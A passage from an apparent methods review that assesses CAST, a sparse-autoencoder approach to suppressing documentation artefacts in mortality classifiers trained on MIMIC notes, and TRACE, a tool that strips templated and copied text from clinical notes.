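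Suppressing features may also remove useful information. One suppressed feature responds to marks such as "( x ) yes - no". The format is an artefact, but the position of the cross records the answer to a question about the patient, and subtracting the feature may make that answer harder to read. Mu and Chen acknowledge that features related to documentation can carry valid clinical information.

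For era-specific proxies, the choice of categories is a bigger problem than individual errors. CAST suppresses only formatting and de-identification artefacts, so it keeps features that Gemini labels "temporal". It also keeps clinical features, including any for a drug or disease that was linked to deaths only in certain years. Catching these proxies would require labels based on how each feature's link with the outcome changed over time, which ten pieces of text can't show.

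### Artefacts that the features do not capture

CAST passes on everything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This preserves clinical information but also unrecognised artefacts, which the layers above can learn to use.

The part outside the features could be large. In the same study, classifiers that used only the autoencoder's features had lower AUROCs than ordinary fine-tuning in every setting, though they were also simpler. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, found a similar gap for a model that reads sequences of coded clinical events instead of notes. When they limited the input to prevent leakage, features predicted death in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original vectors, so a simple classifier evidently couldn't recover all the useful information from the features.

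An artefact can also spread before CAST acts at layer 11. The ten earlier layers can copy information from a section heading into the vectors of neighbouring words, possibly along directions that aren't on the list. Editing the notes would test for this. If deleting the line breaks from a test note changes the CAST model's prediction as much as the ordinary model's, CAST hasn't suppressed their effect.

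Suppressing some of the features probably made little difference in the main test. The examples include features for name and date placeholders written with double asterisks and brackets, as in the older MIMIC-III notes on which the autoencoder also trained. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) state in *MIMIC-IV-Note* that the newer notes replace every identifier with three underscores.

### No test on later years or at another hospital

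The team also applied the trained models to 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012. These notes come from the same hospital and are mostly older than the training data. Mu and Chen say they don't regard this as a test of distribution shift.

This test isn't fully independent either. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*, explain that MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012, and that researchers can't match patients between the two. Mu and Chen don't mention removing the overlap, so the models may have been trained on some of the test stays.

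| Model and layer | CAST's lead in AUROC, MIMIC-IV | CAST's lead in AUROC, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | +0.026 | +0.016 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | +0.018 | +0.024 |
| Longformer, 11 | +0.007 | +0.005 |
| Longformer, 8 | −0.003 | −0.008 |

CAST's lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank on the older notes in three of the four settings. It should have grown if CAST had removed shortcuts tied to the newer notes. CAST also had little lost performance to recover, since the ordinary models' AUROC fell by only 0.005 to 0.021 between the two datasets.

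Robustness to later years and to other hospitals is therefore untested. A rough temporal split would have been possible, because MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2019 and preserves the approximate year of each admission. The CareVue subset of MIMIC-III could provide an independent test on older notes, because it contains only patients who are absent from MIMIC-IV. However, its death rate is too high because it excludes patients who survived and later returned to the hospital.

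### Removing templated and copied text from the notes

Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, offer a simpler alternative that needs neither an autoencoder nor a labelling model. Their program, TRACE, cleans the notes before any classifier reads them, mainly to save computing costs. It works in two ways:

- Many hospitals use record software from the company Epic, which stores the templates and earlier notes that went into each new note. TRACE compares the note with these sources and marks matching passages of at least 50 characters.
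- Where such records are missing, TRACE marks sentences and paragraphs with at least 50 non-space characters that recur. It treats text found in more than five patients' notes as a template, and text repeated within one patient's notes as copied.

TRACE deletes templated passages and keeps the first occurrence of copied ones. Two doctors who didn't know how the passages had been chosen judged that clinicians had written only 0.3% to 6.6% of the marked text themselves. In 100 notes with hand-marked templates, TRACE found 86% of the templated characters.

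To measure the effect on prediction, the team trained classifiers on numerical summaries of the original and the cleaned notes:

| Outcome | Text removed | AUROC, original notes | AUROC, cleaned notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding after birth, Stanford | 31% | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Readmission within 30 days, Stanford | 30% | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Readmission within 30 days, MIMIC-III | 12% | 0.712 | 0.708 |

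None of the differences can be distinguished from zero, and the confidence intervals rule out a loss of more than 0.015. However, the classifiers for readmission caught more of the patients who returned but raised more false alarms, while those for bleeding caught fewer of the patients who bled and raised fewer false alarms. The team chose a new cut-off for each classifier, which may explain these shifts.

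Since the AUROC didn't change, a hospital can delete much of the templated text with little loss of performance on similar notes. This doesn't show that the original classifiers made no use of the templates, because the cleaned notes may contain other words with the same information. The input was also limited to the most recent 32,000 tokens per patient, so shortening the notes allowed older ones to fit, which could have offset a loss in performance. Cahoon and colleagues suggest that cleaned notes may make models more robust across hospitals and periods, but leave testing this to future work.

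The length limit matters for an audit because TRACE would keep short stock text, such as "wish to proceed" or the line "activity status: ambulatory - independent" (about 40 characters), unless it were part of a longer match. Lowering the limit to 25 characters raised the share of text removed from 47% to 49% in a sample of 1,000 patients, but a lower limit also makes TRACE more likely to delete something a doctor meant to record. Even at 50 characters, TRACE can delete a standard description of a normal examination, which is a real finding about the patient.

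The Epic records link each note to its templates, so an auditor could also use them to find era-specific template fragments. The auditor could count how often clinicians used each template in each year, then check whether the words with high SHAP values come from a template the hospital has since replaced.
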